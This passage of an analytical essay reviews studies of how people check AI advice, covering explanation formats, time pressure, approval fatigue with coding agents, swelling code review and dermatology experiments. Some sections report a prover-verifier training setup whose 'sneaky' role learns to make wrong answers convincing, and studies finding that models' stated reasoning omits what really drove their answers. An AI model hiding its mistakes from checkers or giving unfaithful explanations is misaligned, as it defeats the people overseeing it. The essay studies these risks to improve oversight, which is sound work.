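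A pilot study in Zheng, Zheng and colleagues' *Is That Clear?* (2026) also suggests that people find errors more easily when they don't have to look as far. In the study, 21 people reviewed AI recommendations for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat. Six noticed when a recommendation broke a requirement in the instructions they had been given. Only one noticed when a recommendation contradicted a source that they had to consult separately. The sample was small, but the researchers dropped the second kind of error from their main experiment because of this result.

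People used evidence much more in Warren, Sun and colleagues' *Show me the evidence* (2026). Its 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, the AI's certainty and two documents they could open in the same window. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also got a rationale for the verdict, another got a rationale for the AI's certainty, and a third got neither.

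Only three people never opened a document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other information. They used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, a $d'$ of about 1.0. Neither $d'$ nor how often people followed the AI varied much between the three groups.

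The rationales led people to read less. Without one, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had one. Since those groups decided about as well, the rationales may have spared them some unnecessary reading. Reading less could still be a problem if the rationale misdescribed the documents.

Warren and colleagues originally asked people whether each claim was true, with no time limit. In the first trial sessions, people often read the evidence and ignored the AI, since they could answer the question without it. The researchers then changed the question and added a time limit to make people pay attention to the AI. That was reasonable for an experiment about explanations, but the trial sessions suggest that people who already have good evidence may have little use for an account of the AI's reasoning.

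The experiment doesn't show how much the evidence helped, because every group had it. The AI's certainty may also have contributed, since people followed the AI more when its certainty was high. People can read evidence and still weigh it badly. Some participants trusted documents because they contained numbers, although none of the documents named its source.

Two AI assessments can look like two pieces of evidence without adding any information about the case. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment with used cars, some of the 240 participants saw the AI's separate judgements of the photographs and the technical specifications as well as its overall judgement. This made them accept correct advice more often (75% of the time instead of 70%) and reject wrong advice less often (36% instead of 42%).

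The harm came from cases where the two judgements agreed. In those cases, participants caught 25% of the AI's errors when they saw both judgements and 37.5% when they saw only the overall one. But agreement was not a sign that the AI was right, because the cars were chosen so that it was right 75% of the time whether or not the judgements agreed. Both judgements also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake in both. When the judgements disagreed, participants caught about 46% of the errors with or without the extra display. In a real system, disagreement might well predict errors, but people would probably need someone to tell them so.

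### Training a model to be checkable

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier for people to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports OpenAI research on this using school mathematics problems. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, it got more problems right, but people with limited time found its solutions harder to judge.

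Their remedy used two models, a large one that wrote solutions and a smaller one that judged them:

1. The small model learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
2. The large model then practised in two roles. In the helpful role it earned a reward for solutions that were correct and that the small model found convincing. In the sneaky role it earned a reward for solutions that were wrong and convincing.
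3. The small model trained again on a mixture of these solutions, and the cycle repeated.

The judge was meant to accept the helpful role's correct solutions (completeness) and reject wrong ones, even from a model trying to fool it (soundness). A judge that accepts everything would be complete but not sound, like reviewer A, who approves every recommendation.

As training progressed, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately, even though the large model had trained only to convince a small model. But they judged the sneaky ones less accurately, so the same procedure that makes good answers easier to check also produces a model that is better at hiding mistakes from people.

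The legible model also got fewer problems right than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The training raises both $s$ and $q$ in the checking condition. This trade can be worthwhile if readers check the answers. If errors rise from 5% to 8% of answers but readers catch 70% of them instead of 30%, the share of answers with an uncaught error falls from 3.5% to 2.4%. If nobody checks, that share rises from 5% to 8%.

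This work is two years old and relied on problems with known answers. It's harder to train a model this way to write a legible argument for discharging a patient, because someone first has to know which arguments are correct.

### Checking how the system reached its answer

Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explainability. A reader can verify a legible solution without knowing how the model arrived at it. But a bank checking whether its model uses postcodes, or a hospital checking whether a tool will still work with a new scanner, needs to know what produced the output, so the explanation must be faithful to that process. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable an explanation seems to people, and from utility, which is whether it helps them achieve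 their goal.

A common worry is that a model relies on a spurious feature, one that correlated with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. For example, if most of the training scans with bleeding came from one hospital, a model might learn to recognise that hospital's scanner. The model could then seem very accurate until it was used at another hospital.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations computed after the fact would reveal that a model relies on a spurious signal. They planted artificial signals in training images and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They then tried three kinds of explanation, which identified the parts of the input, the concepts or the training examples that influenced the model. All three were ineffective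 when the user didn't already know which signal to look for, especially if the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background.

One likely reason is that a heat map shows where a model's output was sensitive to the image, but not which feature of that area mattered. Colour over the background could mean that the model responded to an object there or to how sharp the picture was. Adebayo and colleagues also found the opposite error, in which explanations of the first kind suggested that a model relied on a spurious signal when it didn't. A hospital could therefore trust a bad model or reject a good one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some after-the-fact explanations may detect unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a common measure for comparing them.

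An AI's written explanation can leave out what caused its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right option was always (A), then asked a new question. The models became more likely to answer (A), but their step-by-step reasoning gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the pattern.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. These models are now well behind the best ones, and planted hints are an unusual influence, so the rates may not apply to current models in ordinary use. But they do show that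 a reader can't rule out a factor just because the explanation doesn't mention it.

Experiments with planted hints can measure faithfulness because the researchers know what influenced the answer. Outside such experiments, faithfulness is hard to measure. The thesis on varied explanations, submitted in July 2026, includes a framework for testing whether existing measures of faithfulness in step-by-step reasoning are reliable. An approver has much less evidence than these researchers, since she usually sees one answer and one rationale.

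### Faithful explanations and useful ones

A faithful explanation can be impossible to use. Fok and Weld give the example of a large linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A list of the weights would describe the model exactly, but nobody could use thousands of numbers to check a recommendation in two minutes.

An unfaithful explanation can also be all the reader needs. The lawyer's tool might have guessed its answer from the general look of the contract, and a separate search program might have found clause 14.2 afterwards. The link would then not show how the tool reached its answer, but the clause would still require 90 days' notice. Fok and Weld compare this with people who reach a conclusion by intuition and justify it afterwards. The order doesn't matter much if others can check the justification. They conclude that faithfulness is less important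 than verifiability for a single decision.

This seems right when the only question is whether the answer is correct, but it doesn't carry over to the loan. Suppose the model refuses an applicant mainly because of her postcode, and a separate program produces an explanation that cites a missed payment in March. The loan officer checks the applicant's record and finds the missed payment. It is relevant, and the refusal may even be based on a good prediction. But the officer can't see that applicants with the same missed payment and a different postcode got their loans. To find out, she would have to change the postcode and run the model again, or compare decisions across many applicants, and an officer with a single file can usually do neither.

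## Time, attention and the volume of decisions

An explanation can help a loan officer catch a mistake only if she reads it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had planned to compare several explanation formats, assuming that participants would read them in detail. They found in the data that people often hadn't.

The 283 participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They gave a first answer based on the student's grades and background, saw the AI's prediction, and then gave a final answer. Most also saw an explanation of which facts had influenced the prediction, shown as highlighting in the student's data, a bar chart or a text. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. One explanation contained a hidden attention test that told participants to choose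 the wrong answer, and 87% of them failed it.

The hidden test probably exaggerates how little people read, because it came with the easiest case, where the AI agreed with an answer every participant had already got right. Across all cases, people spent about half as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. This is a sensible way to save time, but it means people look least closely when they and the AI have made the same mistake. Participants changed an answer the AI had just confirmed in only 0.68% of cases.

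When the AI disagreed with them, participants given a text explanation took about four times as long over their final answer as those given no explanation, and their odds of switching to the AI's answer were 6.5 times as high. Participants given a bar chart took 3.2 times as long, and their odds of switching were 4.9 times as high. But once the statistical model accounted for the format, people who spent longer looking were not significantly more likely to switch.

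The texts also did not clearly help people tell right advice from wrong. Overall, participants switched to the AI's answer in 48% of disagreements when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. Among those who had a text and no previous experience with AI, the figures were 77% and 73%. Getting people to spend longer on an explanation may therefore only make them more willing to accept the advice.

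People may also avoid an explanation because of what it might reveal. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender, using an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided the explanations less when these were purely financial or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden.

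Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. An officer who doesn't know that the model penalises women can follow it and collect her bonus with a clear conscience, so she has a reason to avoid reading the explanation besides the time it takes. A shorter or clearer explanation wouldn't remove that reason, and might strengthen it.

In a second experiment, Chan found that people undervalued explanations even when these would have complemented what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate. He attributes this to a failure to reason contingently, that is, to think through what they would do in each possible case. For example, an officer who knows that an applicant has just changed jobs would benefit from learning whether the model had already counted this. To see the benefit in advance, she has to imagine both answers and notice that she would decide differently in each case.

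### Deciding in a hurry

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when people have a motive to decide well but little time. Participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens, using a set of rules and a list of symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, a correct but inferior one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. It also named an intermediate symptom that led to its recommendation, which participants could check against the rules.

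In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half saw a timer with a recommendation to spend at most a minute on each alien. Some got the AI's advice at the start, while others made their own choice before seeing it. Overreliance here means following the AI when the medicine it recommended was wrong or inferior.

| | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Seconds per alien, no timer | Seconds per alien, timer | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer |
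|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | | |
| Advice at the start | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

The timer made people who saw the advice at the start follow more of the AI's mistakes, but their accuracy hardly fell. People without AI lost 15 percentage points of accuracy, so relying on the advice was a reasonable response to time pressure. At the speeds in the table, someone under time pressure would also treat more aliens in 20 minutes with advice at the start (about 29) than if she had to answer before seeing it (about 22). A doctor with a full waiting room might reasonably choose the faster procedure, unless the extra mistakes were dangerous.

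In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched a timer on and off every five minutes and found no significant rise in overreliance with the timer on. People kept working at much the same pace after it was switched off, so the two conditions weren't very different. If doctors do the same, those who get used to approving quickly on a busy night could continue to do so when they have more time.

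Time pressure doesn't always make people rely more on AI. As Swaroop and colleagues report, Cao and colleagues (2023) studied only the commit-first order, in which people answer before seeing the AI's advice, and varied the time before and after that first answer separately. Less time to study the case did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, and less time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually reduced it. One explanation that fits both sets of results is that people in a hurry tend to keep the answer they already have, which is the AI's if they see it first and their own if they have already committed to one.

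### When errors are rare

A reviewer can also run short of time because she has too many cases. Suppose she spends two minutes on each of 200 recommendations, which takes 400 minutes, most of a working day. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time and she detects 60% of its errors, she catches an average of 2.4 errors, or one for about every 167 minutes of checking.

| Tool's error rate | Errors in 200 cases | Errors caught | Minutes of checking per error caught |
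|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 2.4 | 167 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 0.6 | 667 |

If her time costs $3 a minute, catching an error costs $500 before the tool improves and $2,000 after. By the checking condition, reviewing is then worthwhile only if an average error costs more than $2,000.

Even with no checking at all, the better tool still lets through fewer errors (one) than the worse tool does with a full day of checking (1.6). But the remaining error may be fatal, and the employer may be counting on a review that hardly ever finds anything.

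The table is also based on the optimistic assumption that the reviewer still detects 60% of errors when they become rarer. Psychologists who study visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rayed luggage, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the prevalence effect. People stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report anything. If detection fell to 30% with the better tool, the reviewer would spend 1,333 minutes for each error caught.

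Some of this change can be rational. If Reviewer B, from the earlier example, cared only about accuracy, she would reject about a quarter of her tool's errors when it was wrong 20% of the time. If it were wrong only 2% of the time, she would reject about one error in 400, even though she was just as good at telling right from wrong, because nearly all the recommendations she suspected would be right. An employer who wants her to catch errors therefore has to make clear that missing one is much worse than rejecting good advice. If it were 20 times as bad, she would do best to reject about 40% of the wrong recommendations.

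Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that paying a person to stay vigilant becomes more expensive for an employer as AI improves, according to a summary of their research in the magazine Knowledge at Wharton. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A company might rationally respond by delaying a better tool, relying on the AI alone, or even choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

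The cost rises because the employer usually can't see whether the reviewer is checking. Suppose it pays a bonus $R$ for each case that ends up right. If the tool is wrong with probability $q$ and she detects a share $s$ of its errors, checking raises her chance of the bonus by $q \times s$. With a checking cost of $c$, she will check only if

$$R > \frac{c}{q \times s}.$$

Her two minutes cost $6, so the bonus has to exceed $500 when the tool is wrong 2% of the time and $2,000 when it is wrong 0.5% of the time. The employer has to pay the bonus on almost every case, because almost all of them would have been right without her.

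*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. If pay rises in proportion to the number of right answers, the expected payment needed to keep people checking grows at least as fast as $1/q$. The cost of more elaborate schemes that reward only accuracy also grows without bound as errors disappear, but the proof shows only that it grows at least logarithmically, which is much slower.

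The result doesn't cover a bounty for each AI error that the reviewer corrects. In the example, 2.4 errors at $500 each and 0.6 errors at $2,000 each both come to $1,200, the cost of her day. But the employer would have to find out which corrections were right, and she could work for days without earning anything. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors and paying a bonus for catching them, so her reward depends on how many errors the employer plants rather than how many the AI makes. This works only if she can't tell the planted errors from ordinary cases.

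In these models, reviewers respond to money and know how often the AI is wrong. In practice, their effort may depend on how capable they think the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) takes this possibility into account. There is some experimental evidence that better AI makes people less careful. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes an account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applications for mathematical ability. Recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

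### Higher stakes

If people don't check because they have little to lose, raising the stakes should help, but experiments disagree on whether it does. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a larger bonus for right answers reduced overreliance. Johnson found the opposite with artificial X-rays. He told one group that the disease was life-threatening and that they would start losing a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%. He told the other group that the disease was mild and that they stood to lose £1.50 if their accuracy fell below 75%.

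With AI advice, which was right on 28 of the 40 X-rays, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis than the low-stakes group but still accepted more wrong advice. In the low-stakes group, participants who started with the right answer were more likely to keep it when they took longer. Johnson concludes that participants in the high-stakes group deferred more to wrong advice when they deliberated longer. His estimates support a weaker claim, that the link between taking longer and keeping a right answer almost disappeared in that group.

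Extra effort may have helped less with the X-rays than with the mazes, where a little care was enough to expose a wrong route. Johnson suggests that his X-rays were complex enough to leave participants unsure of their own judgement. Participants also had no explanation to check. Under those conditions, more time may only give people longer to doubt themselves.

Only 52 people took part. Johnson changed the money and the description of the disease together, so it's unclear which mattered. The stakes also applied to the whole session, not each decision. Still, telling an overloaded doctor that lives depend on her is unlikely to help much if she has no good way to check the tool.

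### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser. Many agents ask the user for permission before certain actions, so the user makes a long series of small decisions instead of one decision about the result. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that this form of oversight wears down the people who perform it.

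Mitchell and colleagues point out that while the user is trying to do her own work, she is also supposed to judge whether each action is safe, remember the agent's plan and foresee what the action might lead to. The agent produces reasoning, plans and changes faster than she can read them. After many requests, she may stop paying close attention to what she is approving, which they call approval fatigue. They cite research in which experienced developers coped by trusting that the agent would do what its plan said and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

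Mitchell and colleagues also expect the problem to get worse over time, because people who delegate a task get less practice at it. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. A developer who has stopped writing code may lose the knowledge she needs to recognise a bad change, however much time she has to read it. Mitchell and colleagues argue a position without presenting new data, and they describe some of the evidence on lost skills as early.

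Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how users respond to requests from the company's coding agent. They approve 97% of requests for permission to carry out an action, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests.

The 97% doesn't by itself show that people are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. The comparison with plans isn't conclusive either, because a user may reject a safe plan that isn't what she wanted.

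Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in the session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

This decline looks like approval fatigue, but it may also be a kind of prevalence effect. Someone who has seen 50 harmless requests in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, even if she isn't tired. The experiment can't separate these causes, because it didn't vary how often dangerous commands appeared. The testers were also working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. And Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most of these requests with an automated check.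 Even so, a refusal rate of 13.6% for a clearly dangerous command is very low, and it would have to be much higher to be reassuring.

### More code than people can review

In most software companies, a colleague reviews a developer's proposed change before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows this process at a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of changes each engineer completed. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026.

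The company roughly reached its target after ten months. By then there were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. Humans reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. AI automatically reviewed 84% of changes, up from about 19%.

The percentages understate some of the shift because the total grew so much. The table converts them into numbers of changes for every 100 that developers proposed in early 2025.

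| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A human reviewer commented | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of changes that reviewers commented on rose roughly in line with the number of reviewers. Nearly all the extra changes were approved without comment or went ahead with no human review. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while her silent approvals roughly doubled, which suggests that she had a fairly fixed amount of attention to give. A silent approval isn't necessarily careless, though, since a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing wrong.

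He et al. compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion. So the decline seems to come from the volume of code rather than from people taking less care with AI-written changes as such.

Studies of other projects have mixed results on how much human attention changes made with AI receive. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where humans reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI and typically 8.1 percentage points fewer of those with AI. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a small number of very active people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes written by a person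 with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Yet *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of the five agents it covered drew more comments than human ones, although projects accepted them faster. Comments are an imperfect sign of human attention, since review bots wrote about half of them at the company He and colleagues studied.

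At that company, the share of proposed changes that went into the product fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly. They take these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality under the thinner review, but not as proof that quality held up. The first figure is weak evidence because a lenient reviewer also lets changes through. The second counts only faults that somebody noticed and fixed by undoing the change, so it misses code that works today but is hard to maintain.

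The rate of reversals stayed steady. If the old reviews had been catching many serious errors and nothing had replaced them, more faults should have surfaced later. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught those errors, or perhaps many of the human reviews had never caught much. To find out, the company would have to plant known errors in a sample of changes and count how many its human and automated reviewers each detected.

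## How much the reader needs to know

A reviewer with time to read an explanation may still not know enough to judge it. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kinds of explanation on lay people and doctors. Nature Medicine published the work in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the same main figures for the published version.

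In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training read a short tutorial on melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An AI model made a prediction for every photograph and was right on 10. Some participants saw only the prediction and the model's confidence, while others saw a heat map, three similar cases or a written explanation.

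In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed as many as three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin disease, with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. The table shows how much accuracy changed with AI help, in percentage points. For physicians, it counts only the first diagnosis on their list and adjusts for differences such as age and experience.

| Explanation | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Lay people, all cases | Physicians, all cases |
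|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 |

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by about 2 points at most, whatever explanation they saw. Xu, quoted by Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, attributes the difference between physicians and lay people to how they use the AI. A clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the results for lay people support it much better than the results for physicians do.

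### Why true statements misled lay people

A written explanation raised lay people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong, compared with showing only the prediction and confidence. Neither difference was statistically significant by itself, but written explanations significantly widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice. On these figures, they give higher average accuracy than the prediction and confidence alone whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. A developer who tested only average accuracy would therefore choose them for almost any decent model, even though they do the most damage when the model is wrong.

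Nearly all of the improvement with AI came from participants raising fewer false alarms about harmless moles. Their accuracy on those moles rose by 11 points, while their accuracy on melanomas did not clearly change.

The written explanations came from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images and had no part in the diagnosis. The researchers told it what the diagnostic model had predicted and asked it to give the reasons, leaving out any warning sign that the photograph didn't show. So the text was meant to list only points in favour of the prediction, whatever the prediction was.

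Xu and colleagues found that these explanations rarely described features that weren't there. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and its explanation included "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay person could more or less confirm this from the photograph. But she probably couldn't judge how much the mismatch mattered, which depends on how often harmless moles are lopsided too.

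Suppose 80% of melanomas are asymmetrical, and so are 40% of the harmless moles that worry people enough to photograph them. Asymmetry then favors melanoma 2 to 1. A reader who thinks that only 10% of those harmless moles are asymmetrical will think it favors melanoma 8 to 1. If she started with even odds, she will be 89% sure of melanoma when she should be 67% sure. She has read the explanation and checked it against the photograph, but still badly overestimates the evidence. The tutorial taught participants the warning signs of melanoma, but a dermatologist has also seen many harmless moles that have them.

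Lay people also reacted little to the quality of the written explanations. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, poorly rated written explanations still raised lay people's accuracy about 11 points more than poorly rated heat maps did, and about 9 points more than poorly rated sets of similar cases.

### Physicians with few right answers to lose

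Without AI, the physicians put the right disease first for only 11.5% of the photographs. This reflects the difficulty of the task as well as the physicians' ability, because they could not examine the patient or ask about symptoms. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and Daneshjou, 2024) describes a similar experiment with images of skin disease. Unaided dermatologists got 38% right and unaided primary care physicians 19%, according to The Hospitalist.

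Wrong advice lowers accuracy only when people give up a right answer. Let $h$ be the share of these cases that they would get right alone, and $d$ the share of those right answers that they abandon for the AI's wrong one. Then

$$\text{fall in accuracy} = h \times d.$$

Suppose $d$ is 30%. Reviewers who would get 80% of the cases right alone lose 24 percentage points of accuracy, while those who would get 11.5% right lose only 3.5. The physicians could therefore have deferred to wrong advice quite readily and shown hardly any loss, because replacing one wrong diagnosis with another doesn't lower accuracy.

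The physicians also often didn't follow good advice. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, but with its help they put the right disease first in about 33% and somewhere among their three diagnoses in about 60%. So if they did resist wrong advice, this may have been partly because they were reluctant to put any advice first, which wouldn't mean they were better at telling right advice from wrong.

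Xu and colleagues also classified participants as "deferential" if they were wrong on every case the AI got wrong. This label makes some sense for the lay people. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 70% of the time would get both of those cases wrong only 9% of the time. The label makes less sense for the physicians, who each saw two or three wrong recommendations. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each photograph would still be labeled deferential about three times in four.

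For the same reason, it isn't surprising that physicians classed as deferential did worse without AI. Zewe reports that the most deferential users were the weakest performers, which may be true, but the definition would produce this pattern even if nobody deferred. A better measure would compare how often physicians typed the AI's wrong diagnosis with and without seeing the AI's answer.

Written explanations did seem to help the physicians judge when they were likely to be right. With them, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This could be valuable in a clinic, because a doctor who knows which of her diagnoses may be wrong can send those patients to a specialist. Accuracy rose less with written explanations than with the AI's confidence alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

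### Medical students on the same task

Lay people and physicians did different tasks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of knowledge. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether the AI was right or wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 points lower among people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about skin disease.

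This is the best evidence in the study that subject knowledge protects people, but it depends on the same doubtful label. If everyone ignored the AI, and students got 8% of the cases right and physicians 11.5%, the label would still fit about 81% of students and 74% of physicians. That gap is as large as the one in the study, and the statistical model did not account for how well each person did unaided. The students also relied more on correct advice, which is some reason to think they really did defer more.

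In the preprint's figures, resilience does not rise steadily with clinical experience, although Columbia DBMI describes it as scaling directly. Participants with 10 to 20 years of experience were deferential 16 percentage points less often than those with one to three years. Those with more than 20 years were deferential only 3 points less often than the one-to-three-year group, which could easily be chance.

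### Seeing the AI's answer first

In each experiment, half the participants answered before seeing the AI's advice and again with it visible. The other half saw the advice first, then reconsidered with it hidden. Among physicians given written explanations, the deferential share was 19 points higher when the advice came first. Xu and colleagues take this as clear evidence that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

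I think the 19-point difference among physicians is weak evidence. Dividing 153 physicians among four kinds of explanation and two orders leaves about 19 in each group, so 19 points is about four people. After adjustment, the difference shrank to 12 points and was not statistically significant. With the AI's confidence alone, the order made practically no difference. Among lay people, the deferential share was higher with every kind of explanation when the advice came first, by 8.4 points on average, so the effect may well be real. But in both experiments, people who saw the advice first were about as accurate in the end as those who answered first.

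### Doctors whom wrong advice misled

In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), physicians read chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. They were significantly less accurate when the advice was wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. The label didn't change how much the wrong advice reduced accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, so a low opinion of AI evidently isn't enough to protect people from its mistakes.

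In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced radiologists. These results are compatible with the dermatology experiments if the radiologists could have read most of the images correctly by themselves. The same tendency to defer would then greatly reduce the radiologists' accuracy but barely change that of the primary care physicians, who would have answered few cases correctly without the AI.

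The errors may also have differed in plausibility. A human expert who writes wrong advice about an X-ray will probably choose a mistake that a colleague could make. An image model may confuse two skin diseases that a physician would never confuse, so she can reject the error without knowing the right answer. If so, a doctor's knowledge would protect her best against a system whose mistakes are unlike the ones she would make.

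Explanations can still help people who know the subject well. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI support alone and 82.7% when the AI also explained its advice. With explanations, 34 did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. As with lay people, the average doesn't show whether they caught more of the AI's errors or just accepted more of its correct advice.

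People with less knowledge have more to gain from good advice, as the title of *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) indicates. They may also have the most trouble noticing bad advice. A hospital that gives an AI tool to its least specialised staff because they need it most therefore can't assume they will reliably catch its mistakes.

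### Knowing the subject and knowing the AI

A person can judge an AI's recommendation using knowledge of the subject, such as how often harmless moles are asymmetrical, or knowledge of the AI, such as how often it is wrong and how it produces its explanations. Many organisations train staff in the second kind, often calling it AI literacy. This knowledge is quicker to teach than dermatology, but much of it doesn't help a person identify which recommendations are wrong.

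Suppose a lay person learns that GPT-4V received the diagnosis and then had to find reasons for it. Even without knowing any medicine, she has good grounds to give its explanation less weight, because it would have supplied reasons for the opposite diagnosis too. But that reason applies equally to every such explanation, good or bad. Discounting them all would change her criterion for accepting predictions without making her better at telling right ones from wrong ones. A general warning that AI makes mistakes would have the same effect.

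Knowing where the AI fails is more useful, because it helps the reader tell which cases to doubt. Xu and colleagues looked at individual photographs and found that the AI tended to outperform people when the signs of disease were subtle, but struggled with atypical symptoms or unexpected features in the image. A dermatologist who knew this could give the AI less weight when a rash looked atypical. A lay person could learn the same rule but couldn't apply it without knowing what a typical rash looks like. Some causes of failure, such as a blurred scan, are easier for anyone to recognise, so an employer could teach people with little subject knowledge to look for them.

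The physicians in the ChatGPT trial had training in AI, but planted errors still affected them. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

In the dermatology experiments, lay people who expressed more trust in AI were more often deferential. Lay people with experience of skin disease were also more often deferential, by 13.5 points, perhaps because having a skin disease teaches a person little about diagnosing others. Physicians who solved more of a few short reasoning puzzles were less often deferential. The puzzles may measure a habit of checking one's first answer, or they may just identify people who took the survey seriously.

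How much subject knowledge a reader needs also depends on what the explanation lets her check. The lawyer with a link to clause 14.2 needed to read a notice period and count days. If the explanation had been an argument that a court would probably treat the clause as unenforceable, she would have needed to know the case law, including the cases the tool left out. A developer can therefore sometimes make up for a reader's lack of knowledge by giving her something easier to verify. Nobody seems to have found an explanation that does this for a lay person assessing a photograph of a rash.

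### Losing knowledge through disuse

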